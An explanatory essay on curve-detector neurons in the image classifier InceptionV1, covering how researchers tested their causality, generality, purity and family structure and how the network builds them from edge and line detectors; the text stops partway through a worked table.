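# Curve detectors in vision networks and whether neurons track visual features that people can name

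## What it means to say that a neuron detects something

An image-recognition network is a program that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a guess at what the photograph shows. Engineers choose the outline of the computation, but a training procedure sets the details by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until the program labels most of a large set of example photographs correctly. The network computes its guess using thousands of units that researchers call neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Some of these, called curve detectors, each give high values wherever a photograph contains a curved line near one particular orientation. Other neurons, deeper in the network, seem to respond to eyes, heads or cars. In *Zoom In*, an essay by a group at the AI company OpenAI, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that researchers were divided over whether such neurons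 really track properties that people can name, or only appear to.

### How a neuron gets its value

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, especially InceptionV1. A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three by three. The program lays a filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and records the sum of the products plus a constant (the bias). It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image.

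If each of the filter's three rows holds the weights −1, 0 and 1, and the bias is zero, an even grey patch gives a sum of 0 because the products cancel. A patch whose left column is black (0) and whose other columns are white (1) gives 3. Rotating that patch a quarter turn, so that the black column becomes a black row, gives 0. Mirroring the original patch, so that the black column is on the right, gives −3. These nine weights are therefore enough to pick out a vertical edge with its dark side on the left.

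A step that goes by the name ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative sum with zero. The value before this step is the pre-activation and the value after it is the activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. Later layers run the same arithmetic on the outputs of the layer below instead of on pixels:

a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, j, c) · a_c(x + i, y + j))

Here b is the bias, a_c is the output of neuron c in the layer below, and the sum runs over all neurons in that layer and every offset (i, j) within the filter. When a lower neuron fires at a given offset, it excites the higher neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Since the filter stays the same across the whole image, researchers usually count a filter and its grid of outputs as one neuron, also called a "unit" or "channel".

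A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its value at one position. The field grows with depth. A three-by-three filter that takes its input from another three-by-three filter depends on five by five pixels, and InceptionV1 also shrinks its grids between some layers, which makes the field grow faster. Olah and colleagues report that by the fifth layer, some neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

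InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the task is to sort them into a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. None of the categories is "curve", "edge" or "ear", so if the network computes anything like these, it learned to do so because this helped it tell the categories apart.

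The first three convolutional layers are named conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. The next layers are mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b, which most writers shorten to 3a, 3b and so on. "Mixed" layers run several branches with filters of different sizes in parallel. The label 4e:55 means neuron 55 of layer 4e. The network has around 10,000 neurons, including 1,056 in the five layers up to 3b.

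### Finding out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run many photographs through the network and collect those that activate it most, which researchers call dataset examples. These are the kind of images the network is used on, and researchers can also sample photographs from the middle and bottom of the neuron's activation range. The weakness of this method is that different features often appear together in photographs. If the top hundred photographs all show dogs on grass, the neuron may respond to the dogs, the fur or the grass.

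Feature visualization instead creates an image that makes a chosen neuron fire strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the procedure, which starts from an image of random noise. Because every step of the network is differentiable, the program can calculate for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would make the neuron fire more strongly. It adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats this many times. The target may be the neuron's value at one position or, as for most of the images in the article, its values across the whole grid.

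Without constraints, this process produces an image full of fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly but look like nothing recognisable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert connect these patterns with adversarial examples, images that fool a network through changes people can hardly see, and say they do not fully understand why the patterns form. Researchers therefore constrain the image. They may penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also discourages legitimate edges. They may shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. Or they may generate the image with a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This method gives the most realistic pictures but leaves the most doubt about where their content came from, since the second network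 may have supplied it.

A single picture can also show just one of several things that activate a neuron. To show more of them, the article adds a diversity term. The program optimises several images at once, measures which filters of the layer tend to fire together in each, and penalises images whose patterns of joint firing are similar. Neuron 4a:143, for example, seems to respond to a furry texture rather than specifically to the tops of dogs' heads. The plain visualization suggests a dog's head because it contains two eyes under downward-curving edges. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upward, but the furry texture stays. The dataset examples also support this reading, since they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

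The appendix to *Feature Visualization* has pictures of this kind for all of InceptionV1's neurons from 3a to 5b. Google Research (2017), in an announcement of the same title, summed up the sequence as edges, textures, patterns, and then parts of objects. That describes how the pictures look to people. The dispute is over whether it also describes what the neurons compute.

### Meaningful features

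Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that turns an image into one number. Every neuron is a feature in this sense, and so is every weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, which they call a direction. They define a meaningful feature more narrowly, as one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. The response need not be clean or perfect.

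A property is "articulable" if people can describe it, even if no word for it exists yet. In the early layers, Olah and colleagues found neurons that fire when one side of the receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, as happens where a sharp object stands before a blurred background. Nobody had predicted these neurons, and they puzzled the group at first, but one sentence is enough to describe what they detect. Allowing whole sentences makes the claim easier to satisfy than it may sound. It also risks making the claim too easy to satisfy, because a long enough sentence can describe almost anything.

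The word "genuinely" does more work, because people who say that a neuron detects dogs may mean any of three things.

People who say that a neuron detects dogs may mean that its activity correlates with dogs, so it is high for photographs with dogs and low for the rest. Dataset examples can show this. They may mean that the dog causes the neuron to respond, so that adding a dog to an image raises the activation and removing it lowers it, whatever else the image contains. Showing this requires intervening on the image, as feature visualization does, or drawing artificial images in which only one property varies. Or they may mean that the rest of the network uses the neuron as a sign of dogs. The evidence for that is in the weights that lead out of the neuron and in what the network can no longer do when researchers silence it.

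One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. Most photographs that activate 4a:143 could show dogs, and the correlation would be real, yet the spoon indicates that texture is the cause. Later layers might still use the neuron successfully as evidence for dogs, because fur and dogs go together in ImageNet. A neuron may also respond to exactly the property its name suggests while nothing downstream depends on it. The definition of a meaningful feature requires only the causal claim. One of Olah and colleagues' seven arguments that curve detectors really detect curves does concern use, since the neurons that take input from them respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that involve curves. Most of the other arguments concern cause, and only the one from dataset examples rests on correlation alone.

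Feature visualization gives limited support to the causal claim. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more or because a constraint favoured it, so the image shows something sufficient to excite the neuron. It does not rule out other stimuli that would also excite it. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that even their whole set of arguments cannot fully exclude some rare second kind of stimulus.

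### The disagreement in 2020

In the textbook account of deep learning, each layer combines the features of the layer below into more abstract ones. By 2020, several papers had reported neurons that fit this account, including detectors for eyes, heads and cars. Olah and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) as one example. They write that many researchers treated the existence of meaningful neurons as an almost trivial fact.

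Many others did not believe that neurons track features people can name, for differing reasons. Some papers argued that networks rely mainly on texture and local structure. Robert Geirhos, first author of *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), told The Register (2019) that a network might recognise a car by a tyre pattern found only in pictures of cars, since a car's outline is large and changes with the viewpoint while the pattern stays the same. On this view, a "car detector" may correlate very well with cars and still respond to something else. Ilyas and colleagues went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), arguing that networks use patterns people cannot perceive.

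Another objection was that meaningful features, where they exist, matter less to the network than uninterpretable ones. Olah and colleagues cite Morcos and colleagues' *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018) for this view. There was also a suspicion that researchers were misreading what neurons detect. As an example, Olah and colleagues cite Donnelly and Roegiest's (2019) analysis of a neuron in a text model that had seemed to track whether a product review was positive or negative.

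The two sides partly misunderstood each other. Olah and colleagues remark that people lacked clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". The difference is real and testable. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) compares two neurons from the same layer of VGG-19, another image classifier. The first responds to a dark grid on a brighter background, whatever the position and direction of the lines, as long as their spacing is right. The second responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, in many sizes and colours, but is sensitive to where the shape lies. The paper calls the first a texture detector and the second a shape detector.

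Both are meaningful by the definition in *Zoom In*, since anyone can put a property like "a dark grid on a brighter background" into words. The claim that networks consist of meaningful features could therefore hold even if the finding that they rely on texture is entirely correct, though many of the names people gave those features would be wrong, especially "car" and "dog head". Imperceptible patterns challenge the claim more directly, because no words would describe them.

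Olah and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons had led them to believe that the typical neuron (or, in some cases, direction) is understandable. Their experience deserves some credence, but it does not establish what share of neurons are understandable. They also acknowledged clear exceptions, such as neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They described their claims as speculative and thought a strong version was worth stating even if it turned out to be false.

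### Why curves

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepted that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, or more exactly Gabor filters, which respond to a light-dark boundary or a few stripes at one orientation. Few sceptics accepted that networks contain detectors for faces or ears. Olah and colleagues chose to study curve detectors partly because they fall between these two cases. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) adds that it is unsurprising for a vision system to detect curves, because biologists had already found curve-detecting cells in the visual cortex of animals and it is easy to imagine how a network could build curve detectors from edge detectors.

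Curves are also practical to study, because a program can draw any number of them and vary the orientation, radius or colour while holding everything else fixed. Testing the causal claim requires exactly this kind of intervention. For a dog's head, the nearest equivalent is a three-dimensional model viewed from many angles, which takes far more work. The main family of curve detectors is also in layer 3b, only a few layers above the pixels, so a researcher can trace every connection back to the image. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this to work out the network's method from its weights and rebuild it by hand. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, judged that curve detectors were probably the best-characterised neurons in the network.

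Curves are a favourable case, chosen because they are tractable. Success with them is therefore rather weak evidence that neurons also detect ears or cars, although failure would have badly weakened the case for meaningful features.

Whether anyone can read a network at all depends on whether most of its neurons are meaningful. If they are, a weight between two neurons links two things a person can name, so that, for example, a wheel low in the window counts towards a car. A group of connected neurons is then a small algorithm that people can test, because editing a particular weight should change a particular response. With enough work, one could hope to reverse-engineer the whole network this way and base claims about its overall behaviour on claims about its parts. That would take a lot of work. The OpenAI group first allowed a week for the curve family and ended up spending months, although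 they also thought that the main function of most families is obvious at a glance. If most neurons are not meaningful, a reader can learn much less from the weights. Olah and colleagues point out that when two neurons have five unrelated meanings each, a connection between them amounts to 25 connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

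## How curve detectors respond to images

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 contains ten curve detectors. Each fires most for curves at one orientation, its preferred orientation, and fires less as a curve turns away from it. Their activations rise above zero at only about a tenth of the positions in photographs.

The group thought it fairly easy to show that when one of these neurons fires strongly, the image reliably contains a curve. It expected more resistance to four other claims. Causality means that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. Generality means that the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that the neuron has no meaningful second function. The family claim is that the curve neurons together cover every orientation.

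These claims can fail separately. A neuron that fired only for thin black arcs would satisfy causality but not generality, while one that fired for every sort of curve and also for snouts would satisfy generality but not purity. The group ran the experiments that required a lot of manual work on a single neuron, 3b:379, and argued that the core ideas also apply to the other nine.

### Causality

Feature visualization produced curves every time the group ran it on these neurons, even with the diversity term. The method can reveal when a neuron has several functions of similar strength, as it does for neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. Oddly, the two sides of the curve in the curve neurons' pictures have bright, opposite hues, and short lines stick out from the curve at right angles.

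An optimised picture activates the neuron as strongly as the program can manage. At ordinary levels of activation the neuron might behave differently, for instance by firing weakly for a second kind of stimulus that the optimisation never reaches. Photographs show the ordinary levels but bring back the problem of correlation. Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks. A clock has a curved rim, but it also has numerals and hands, and the neuron returns only one number for the whole patch of image in its receptive field, so we can't tell from that number which part of the patch produced it.

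The group therefore turned to attribution methods, which divide a neuron's value among its inputs. The pre-activation of a 3b neuron is a weighted sum of activations in layer 3a, so each input's share is its activation times its weight. Suppose only three neurons in 3a matter, with activations of 5, 2 and 0 and weights of 3, −4 and 10. Their shares are 15, −8 and 0, and the pre-activation is 7 plus the bias. The third neuron contributes nothing for this photograph, despite its large weight, because its activation is 0. The group took the absolute values of the shares (here 15, 8 and 0) to include inputs that lowered the neuron's value, and ran feature visualization on that combination of 3a neurons. For each photograph, this produced a drawing of what layer 3a had detected and passed on to 3b:379, and the drawings showed curves.

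This arithmetic is slightly idealised because the curve detectors receive 3a's activations through a narrow intermediate step that compresses them, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their multiplied-out weights ignore one ReLU there. A more serious limitation is that the drawing is made of the patterns that most excite 3a neurons, and the relevant 3a neurons are largely early curve and line detectors. If one of them had fired for something other than a curve, the drawing would still contain a curve. Attribution therefore traces a curve detector's response to neurons in 3a but doesn't establish what caused those neurons to fire.

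Artificial images avoid this difficulty. The group wrote a program that draws curves of any orientation and radius, with no clock or wheel around them. The best drawing pushed the neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The standard deviation measures how widely the neuron's values typically spread around their average. High values are less rare here than under a bell curve, because the neuron's distribution has a longer tail, but 24 is still extraordinary. When Gorton repeated the test in 2024, she also reported responses in standard deviations to show how unusual such high values are.

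The group based its argument for causality on feature visualization and attribution. The drawn curves are arguably better evidence because the experimenter drew each curve without the other features that usually appear with it.

### Generality

The group also used drawn curves to test generality, following similar experiments on curve-detecting cells in animals. It drew curves at many combinations of orientation and radius and plotted the neuron's activation as a heatmap over the two variables. The neuron responds most strongly to curves with about the same orientation and curvature as the feature visualization. It also responds across a wide range of radii. The active region of the heatmap is triangular because the neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter.

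The triangle follows from geometry. An arc turns through an angle, in radians, equal to its length divided by its radius. An arc 60 pixels long turns through about 115 degrees if its radius is 30 pixels, about 57 degrees if the radius is 60, and less than 6 degrees if the radius is 600. A tight curve can therefore contain a stretch at the neuron's preferred orientation even when the curve as a whole is well off it, whereas a nearly straight curve has to match almost exactly. A straight edge is a curve of infinite radius, and the neurons do respond partially to edges within a narrow band of orientations.

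Colour, fill and lighting matter much less. Responses to photographs had already suggested this, and the group confirmed it by drawing curves as lines and as filled shapes, with and without colour. It described the neurons as "largely invariant" to such cosmetic properties, but colour does have some effect. Olah and colleagues report that the neurons respond better when the two sides of a curve differ in colour, and the opposite hues in the feature visualizations suggest the same.

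The triangles in the heatmaps are wispy rather than solid, because changes in orientation or radius that a person can barely see sometimes move the activation by several standard deviations. The group called the neurons fragile and non-robust. It had found the same weakness in other families of neurons, as early as the edge detectors in the second layer, conv2d1. The drawings vary only in orientation and radius, while a photograph can vary independently in every pixel, so the group expected that searching through pixel changes would find worse cases.

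The group treated fragility as a defect of networks in general, not as a refutation of generality. It proposed to study the defect in early layers, hoping to make single neurons or even whole models more robust. That seems reasonable, but the defect limits what the claim of generality can mean. Across many small variations, 3b:379 responds to curves near its preferred orientation, but its activation for one particular curve is an unreliable measure of how well that curve is aligned.

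Summary plots can hide this unreliability. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses drawn curves to examine vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches. For each angle, the procedure takes the highest activation across all patches and all images with that angle. A plot of these maxima shows only the best response at each orientation, so it omits any curve that fails to excite the detector because its radius is slightly different.

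### Purity

Purity is the hardest of the four claims to establish because it concerns everything else the neuron might respond to. The group first looked at the full range of values that 3b:379 takes on ImageNet, including the negative ones that ReLU removes. These pre-activation values average about −200, and only 11% exceed zero. The values above zero follow an exponential distribution, so the number of cases falls by the same factor with each equal increase in activation. Even when the neuron fires, most activations are weak and strong ones are very rare.

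In random samples from across this range, the strongest activations come from curves that resemble the feature visualization. Weak positive activations come from curves that are slightly wrong, such as those that are too flat or somewhat off the preferred orientation. Near zero, most images show straight lines or have no arc at all, although a few show curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values come from curves even further from the preferred orientation, so the neuron is closer to firing when an image has no curve than when it has a clear curve facing the wrong way.

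To check this impression, one of the researchers labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, with bands 100 units wide, and the labeller sorted them into four classes:

- A curve has an orientation similar to that of the feature visualization and crosses most of the width of the image.
- An imperfect curve is similar but has at least one significant defect, for example an angle that interrupts the arc.
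- An opposing curve differs from the feature visualization by more than 45 degrees.
- An unrelated image has no curve.

The classes separated cleanly by activation, and 3b:379 was highly selective for curves when it fired strongly. Hiding the activations from the labeller removed the most obvious source of bias, but the labeller was an author who already knew the neuron well. Because only one person labelled the images, it is unknown how far other people would have agreed. Distill, the online journal that published the series, asked readers to treat it as early-stage exploratory research, which is a fair description of this experiment.

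The neuron also fired for many images that the labeller had put in neither of the classes for suitable curves. The group argued that many of these images do contain subtle curves. After hundreds of images, the labeller could no longer be sure whether a faint curve was really there, because looking at one kind of shape for a long time produces afterimages. Attribution revealed curves that he had missed, and the group concluded that in such cases the neuron is a "superhuman curve detector".

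The conclusion may be right, but the argument for it is partly circular. The drawings from attribution consist of patterns that excite early curve and line detectors, so they tend to look curved whether or not the photograph contains a curve. A second set of labellers who knew nothing about the neuron would have been a better check on the first set than the network's own activity.

How much the unexplained images matter depends on how one counts them. The labelled sample had equal numbers of images from each activation band, but in ImageNet far more images fall in the weak bands than in the strong ones. When the group weighted the labels by probability density, or how often each level of activation occurs, the strong activations became too small to see on the plot. By this count, 3b:379 is mostly inactive and otherwise fires weakly, often for no obvious reason.

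The group proposed to weight each level by its contribution to expected value instead. The expected value of an activation is its average over the dataset:

E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of cases in which the activation equals a, so each level contributes a · p(a) to the expected value. An activation of zero contributes nothing, however common it is. Larger activations count for more because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. One activation of 400 therefore changes those sums as much as eight activations of 50. In an exponential distribution, activations more than three times the mean make up 5% of all firings but supply 20% of the expected value.

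To find how much of the expected value comes from curves, one multiplies each level's contribution by q(a), the fraction of images at that level with a suitable label, and divides by the total:

share from curves = Σ a · p(a) · q(a) / Σ a · p(a)

Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. The table describes a neuron with only three levels of activation.

| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
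| Activation | 50 | 300 | 700 |
| Share of all firings | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Images with a curve label | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Contribution to the average | 45 | 27 | 7 |
| Part of it from curves | 9 | 21.6 | 7 |

Curves account for only 26% of this neuron's firings but 48% of its expected value (37.6 out of 79). In the real data for 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55%.

The remaining 45% is a lot for a neuron that is supposed to respond to only one feature. The group attributed it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. It also considered the measure conservative, because the network's max pooling steps pass on only the highest value in a neighbourhood, which gives strong activations even more influence than their size suggests. These explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from the 55% figure alone whether an image is a mislabelled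 curve or evidence of a genuine second function, and the figure rests on one person's judgement of one neuron.

The group did not report recall either, meaning the share of all curves that make the neuron fire. On the plot of probability density, most images labelled as curves seem to produce weak activations or none. The group thought this was at least partly due to labelling errors combined with the rarity of clear curves. Suppose the neuron stays silent for 890 out of 1,000 patches, and the labeller wrongly calls 2% of those patches curves. That makes about 18 false curves, which could easily outnumber the strong activations in the whole thousand. Recall would then depend mainly on the labeller's mistakes, which is why the group left it out. This is a good reason to distrust the number, but it remains unknown how many real curves 3b:379 misses.

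The neurons also respond somewhat to straight edges, so they might fire for any shape at the right orientation. Testing every possible shape is impossible, so the researchers tested angles, varying their orientation and size in the same way as for curves. The responses to angles form two lines on the heatmap. Along each line, one arm of the angle runs in the direction of the curve's tangent. The activation is highest where the two lines meet, at the angle most like the neuron's preferred curve. The researchers then rounded off the corner in steps until the angle became an arc. With each step, the strongest activation rose and the area between the two lines filled in, until it formed the triangle typical of curves.

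The response to angles therefore looks like a by-product of detecting curves piece by piece, since an angle contains two pieces of a curve without the part that joins them. Olah and colleagues likewise report that the neurons do not fire strongly for sharp corners or straight lines. The hand-built curve neurons in *Curve Circuits* offer some further support, because their weights implement only curve detection, yet they respond approximately as the natural neurons do to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. But a comparison on drawn curves could not have revealed a response to something entirely different. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing in the natural weights, but they say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

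The feature visualizations also show short lines perpendicular to the curve. Curve detectors fire slightly more when such lines run inwards or outwards from the curve, an effect that the group called combing. The group offered several explanations without favouring one. Many curves in the modern world have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on the rim of a clock. Combing might also allow the network to use curve detectors to recognise fur. Or it might increase contrast. Curves in the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron most, so a sharp change in orientation beside the curve may help the detector, and perpendicular lines provide a sharper change than plain colour does.

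The group's last suggestion was that combing has no use of its own and is a side effect of how the network builds its detectors. A curve detector has to distinguish one strong line from a repeating texture such as stripes, and it seems to do this through weak inhibition from lines parallel to the curve. With an ordinary negative weight, this inhibition would grow with the strength of the parallel lines. The network could limit it by giving the detector a small positive input from neurons for perpendicular lines, which parallel lines would turn off. The detector could then lose only that small input, and the layer below would need no special neurons for this purpose. A similar pattern exists in earlier layers, where perpendicular lines in conv2d0 inhibit the edge detectors of conv2d1.

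Combing also occurs in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, where fur is presumably less important than in ImageNet, which includes a hundred breeds of dog. It also occurs in line detectors and in practically every shape detector derived from lines. This fits the idea that combing is a side effect of how the detectors are built better than the idea that it helps them respond to wheels and clocks, but the evidence is thin. The group also mentions a neuron in V4, a region of the visual cortex, in a macaque monkey. One of the images that excited it most was a circle with lines sticking outwards. Combing is a nuisance in practice, because when the group used attribution to trace the outlines in photographs, lines and curves came out clearly but with unwanted perpendicular lines growing from them.

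### Family

Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves and the importance of families of neurons. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus varies. To make a joint tuning curve, the group took photographs that made one curve neuron fire, rotated them, and recorded the response of the whole family at each angle. Each neuron's response is roughly a bell curve around its preferred orientation. As the photograph rotates and one neuron gradually stops firing, the neuron with the next preferred orientation starts.

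Olah and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. The experiment does not show what that thing is, because rotating a photograph of a clock also rotates the numerals and hands. The same pattern appears with drawn curves, without these other details.

Not every network unit responds to rotation with a single smooth peak. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compares units of convolutional networks with neurons from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. As an object rotated, the response of most of the biological neurons often followed a bell curve, while the network units typically had several separate peaks. The comparison concerns whole objects and late layers, including those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, so it does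 not contradict the results for curves in 3b.

The group introduced the radial tuning curve to show the whole family at once. In this plot, direction from the centre represents the orientation of a drawn curve and distance represents the activation, so each neuron forms a petal. The petals of the 3b family leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations help to fill these gaps. Gorton's tests on drawn curves confirmed the known detectors and the gaps, and she found further curve features, spread over several neurons, at some of the missing orientations. The claim that the ten neurons span all orientations is therefore only roughly true if other neurons are excluded.

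InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers, from conv2d2 to 4a, and their responses change from one layer to the next. In conv2d2, some neurons respond to concentric curves, a set of small arcs at the same orientation with increasing radii. Others respond to combed edges, where several short lines stick out from a longer one. Both types fire for one range of orientations, as the 3b neurons do, but they also fire weakly for a range 180 degrees away. The group called these weaker responses echoes. The curve neurons in 3a respond without concentric arcs and resemble those in 3b in many ways, but they still have echoes, which the 3b neurons lack. The group thought the curve neurons in 4a are better understood as detectors of particular objects, such as the rims of cups.

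An analysis by Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) in *Structuring Sparsity* suggests one way to describe an echo. They searched the activity of InceptionV1 for blocks, which are small groups of directions that a network uses together, and found a single block that stays active for curves at every orientation. They then rotated drawn curves through a full circle and split the block's response into harmonics, which are wave-like components that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The components that repeat once, twice and three times account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively.

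A component that repeats twice per turn has the same value for a curve and for its opposite. Fel and colleagues propose that curve neurons whose response repeats every 180 degrees are reading this component. By the same reasoning, an echo could come from a mixture. Let θ be the angle between a curve and the neuron's preferred orientation, and let the response be

r(θ) = max(0, b + A cos θ + B cos 2θ)

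With A = 3, B = 2 and b = 2, the response is 7 at the preferred orientation, 0 at 90 degrees and 1 at 180 degrees, so it has a strong peak and a weak second one. If B is 0, the response at 180 degrees falls to zero and the second peak disappears.

Enough harmonics can reproduce any response on a circle, so finding some power in the higher ones proves little. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this and show that their result differs clearly from a random baseline. The formula describes the shape of an echo but doesn't explain why early curve neurons have one. The echo probably arises because an arch and a bowl, which are the same curve turned by 180 degrees, both run horizontally at the midpoint. A neuron that relies partly on the direction of the line there will receive some excitation from either. The 3b neurons also receive inhibition from early curve detectors in opposing orientations, which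 would cancel that excitation.

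## How the network builds a curve detector from its weights

Tests on drawings and photographs only sample a neuron's behaviour, so they might all miss a rare second trigger. A curve detector responds to every image through the weights on its inputs, and researchers can read all of these weights. But a weight of 0.3 means little until we know what the neuron at the other end detects. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare interpreting weights to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, whose variables no longer have names. They use each neuron's feature visualization as its name.

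The names people give neurons can be wrong, and a wrong name in a low layer would distort the interpretation of every layer above it. This risk is smaller than usual for curve detectors because the chain of neurons leading to them is short and starts with first-layer filters, which can be understood without names. These filters apply directly to pixel colours, so anyone can view their weights as small pictures.

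### From edges to early curves

The first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of Gabor filters and of filters that respond to a contrast between two colours. A Gabor filter depends on which side of an edge is dark. After ReLU, the nine-weight filter described earlier gives 3 for a vertical edge with its dark side on the left and 0 for the mirror image. Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, so for the same two patches the partner gives 0 and 3. Many neurons in the next layer, conv2d1, have positive weights from both partners. If both weights are 1 and s is the first filter's sum, such a neuron computes

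max(0, s) + max(0, −s)

It gives 3 for both patches and 0 for even grey, so it detects a vertical edge whichever side is dark. Neurons like this are called complex Gabors, after the "complex cells" of the visual cortex, which behave similarly. Curve detectors build on complex Gabors, which probably explains part of the curve detectors' tolerance for changes in brightness.

The filters of conv2d2 are three by three, so they can combine edges at neighbouring positions. About a quarter of the layer's neurons are line detectors, which combine edges that continue in the same direction. A neuron detects a tiny curve if the edges it combines turn slightly from one position to the next. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) suggest that the layer's neurons for concentric arcs help later curve detectors to accept a wide range of radii. Later curve detectors also take input from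 the combed-edge neurons, which contribute to the combing effect.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, traced the weights from colour-contrast neurons to line detectors. For all the hues they examined, a change of colour across a line excites the line detector, and a change of colour along the line inhibits it. Curve detectors take input from line detectors, which may explain why they prefer curves with different colours on the two sides.

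Layer 3a contains larger curve detectors, which still have echoes. These early curve detectors and line detectors supply the main input to the ten curve detectors in 3b. According to *Curve Circuits*, Gabor filters turn into "proto-lines", which build lines and early curves, and these combine into full curves. At every step, a family of detectors for simpler shapes has positive weights along the tangent of the shape it helps build.

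### One grid of weights for each pair of neurons

To save computation, the network connects 3a to the curve detectors in 3b in two steps. A one-by-one convolution, called a bottleneck, first mixes the 256 neurons of 3a into 32 intermediate channels, separately at each position. The curve detectors then apply their five-by-five filters to these 32 channels. The network therefore doesn't store a grid of 25 weights, one for each filter position, between each neuron in 3a and each curve detector, as it would if the filters were applied to 3a directly.

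To recover a direct connection, they multiply the two sets of weights:

W(i, j, c) = Σ U(i, j, k) · V(k, c)

Here V(k, c) is the weight from neuron c in layer 3a to channel k of the bottleneck, U(i, j, k) is the weight from that channel to the curve detector at offset (i, j), and the sum runs over all channels k. Suppose an early curve detector feeds only two channels, with weights of 2 and −1, and the weights from these channels to the curve detector at one position are 0.5 and 0.25. The direct weight at that position is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.75. Repeating this for all 25 positions gives the grid.

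*Visualizing Weights* calls the results expanded weights. In practice, software computes them as gradients after replacing each non-linear step with the nearest linear one. Each gradient measures how much the later neuron's value changes when the earlier one changes slightly. The paper skips the bottleneck because so much information passes through so few channels that a single channel often has several unrelated meanings.

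The product leaves out the ReLU between the two convolutions. Suppose a channel computes max(0, a − b) from two neurons in 3a, and the curve detector gives this channel a weight of 2. The expanded weights are then +2 for a and −2 for b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the result is 4 with or without the ReLU. If a is 1 and b is 3, the expanded weights predict −4, but the channel actually contributes 0, so the expanded weights exaggerate the inhibition.

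Multiplying the weights over two layers can also hide a real connection. Boundary detectors in layer 3b respond to a change between fine and coarse detail, whichever side the fine detail is on, because they receive excitation from neurons for both arrangements. Fine detail on the left excites one kind of neuron and inhibits the other, so the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights and the boundary detector appears unaffected by fine detail. The effects don't cancel in the actual network because ReLU sets a neuron's output to zero when its summed input is negative. An empty grid of multiplied weights is therefore poor evidence that two neurons are unrelated. The grids of the curve detectors are easier to trust because they contain a clear pattern, although the exact sizes of the weights are still approximate.

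### Excitation along the arc, inhibition from the opposite curve

The grid between an early curve detector and a 3b curve detector of the same orientation has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a search for "tangent curves", in which the later neuron uses the earlier one to detect small pieces of curve that run in the same direction as its arc at each point. The grid for an early detector of the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same arc. If the early detector is slightly rotated relative to the later one, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two line up better.

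A toy example shows what the negative weights contribute. In this example, a detector for arches, which are shaped like the top of a circle, takes input from the left, top and right of its arc. At each position, it has a weight of +1 from an early arch detector and −1 from an early detector for bowls, which are upside-down arches. Its bias is zero. Each early detector outputs 4 for a curve in its own orientation, 2 for a straight line along its tangent and, because of its echo, 1 for a curve in the opposite orientation.

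We can present an arch that follows the whole arc, and a horizontal line and a bowl that each touch only the top of the arc.

| | Left | Top | Right | Sum | Response after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching arch | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 9 | 9 |
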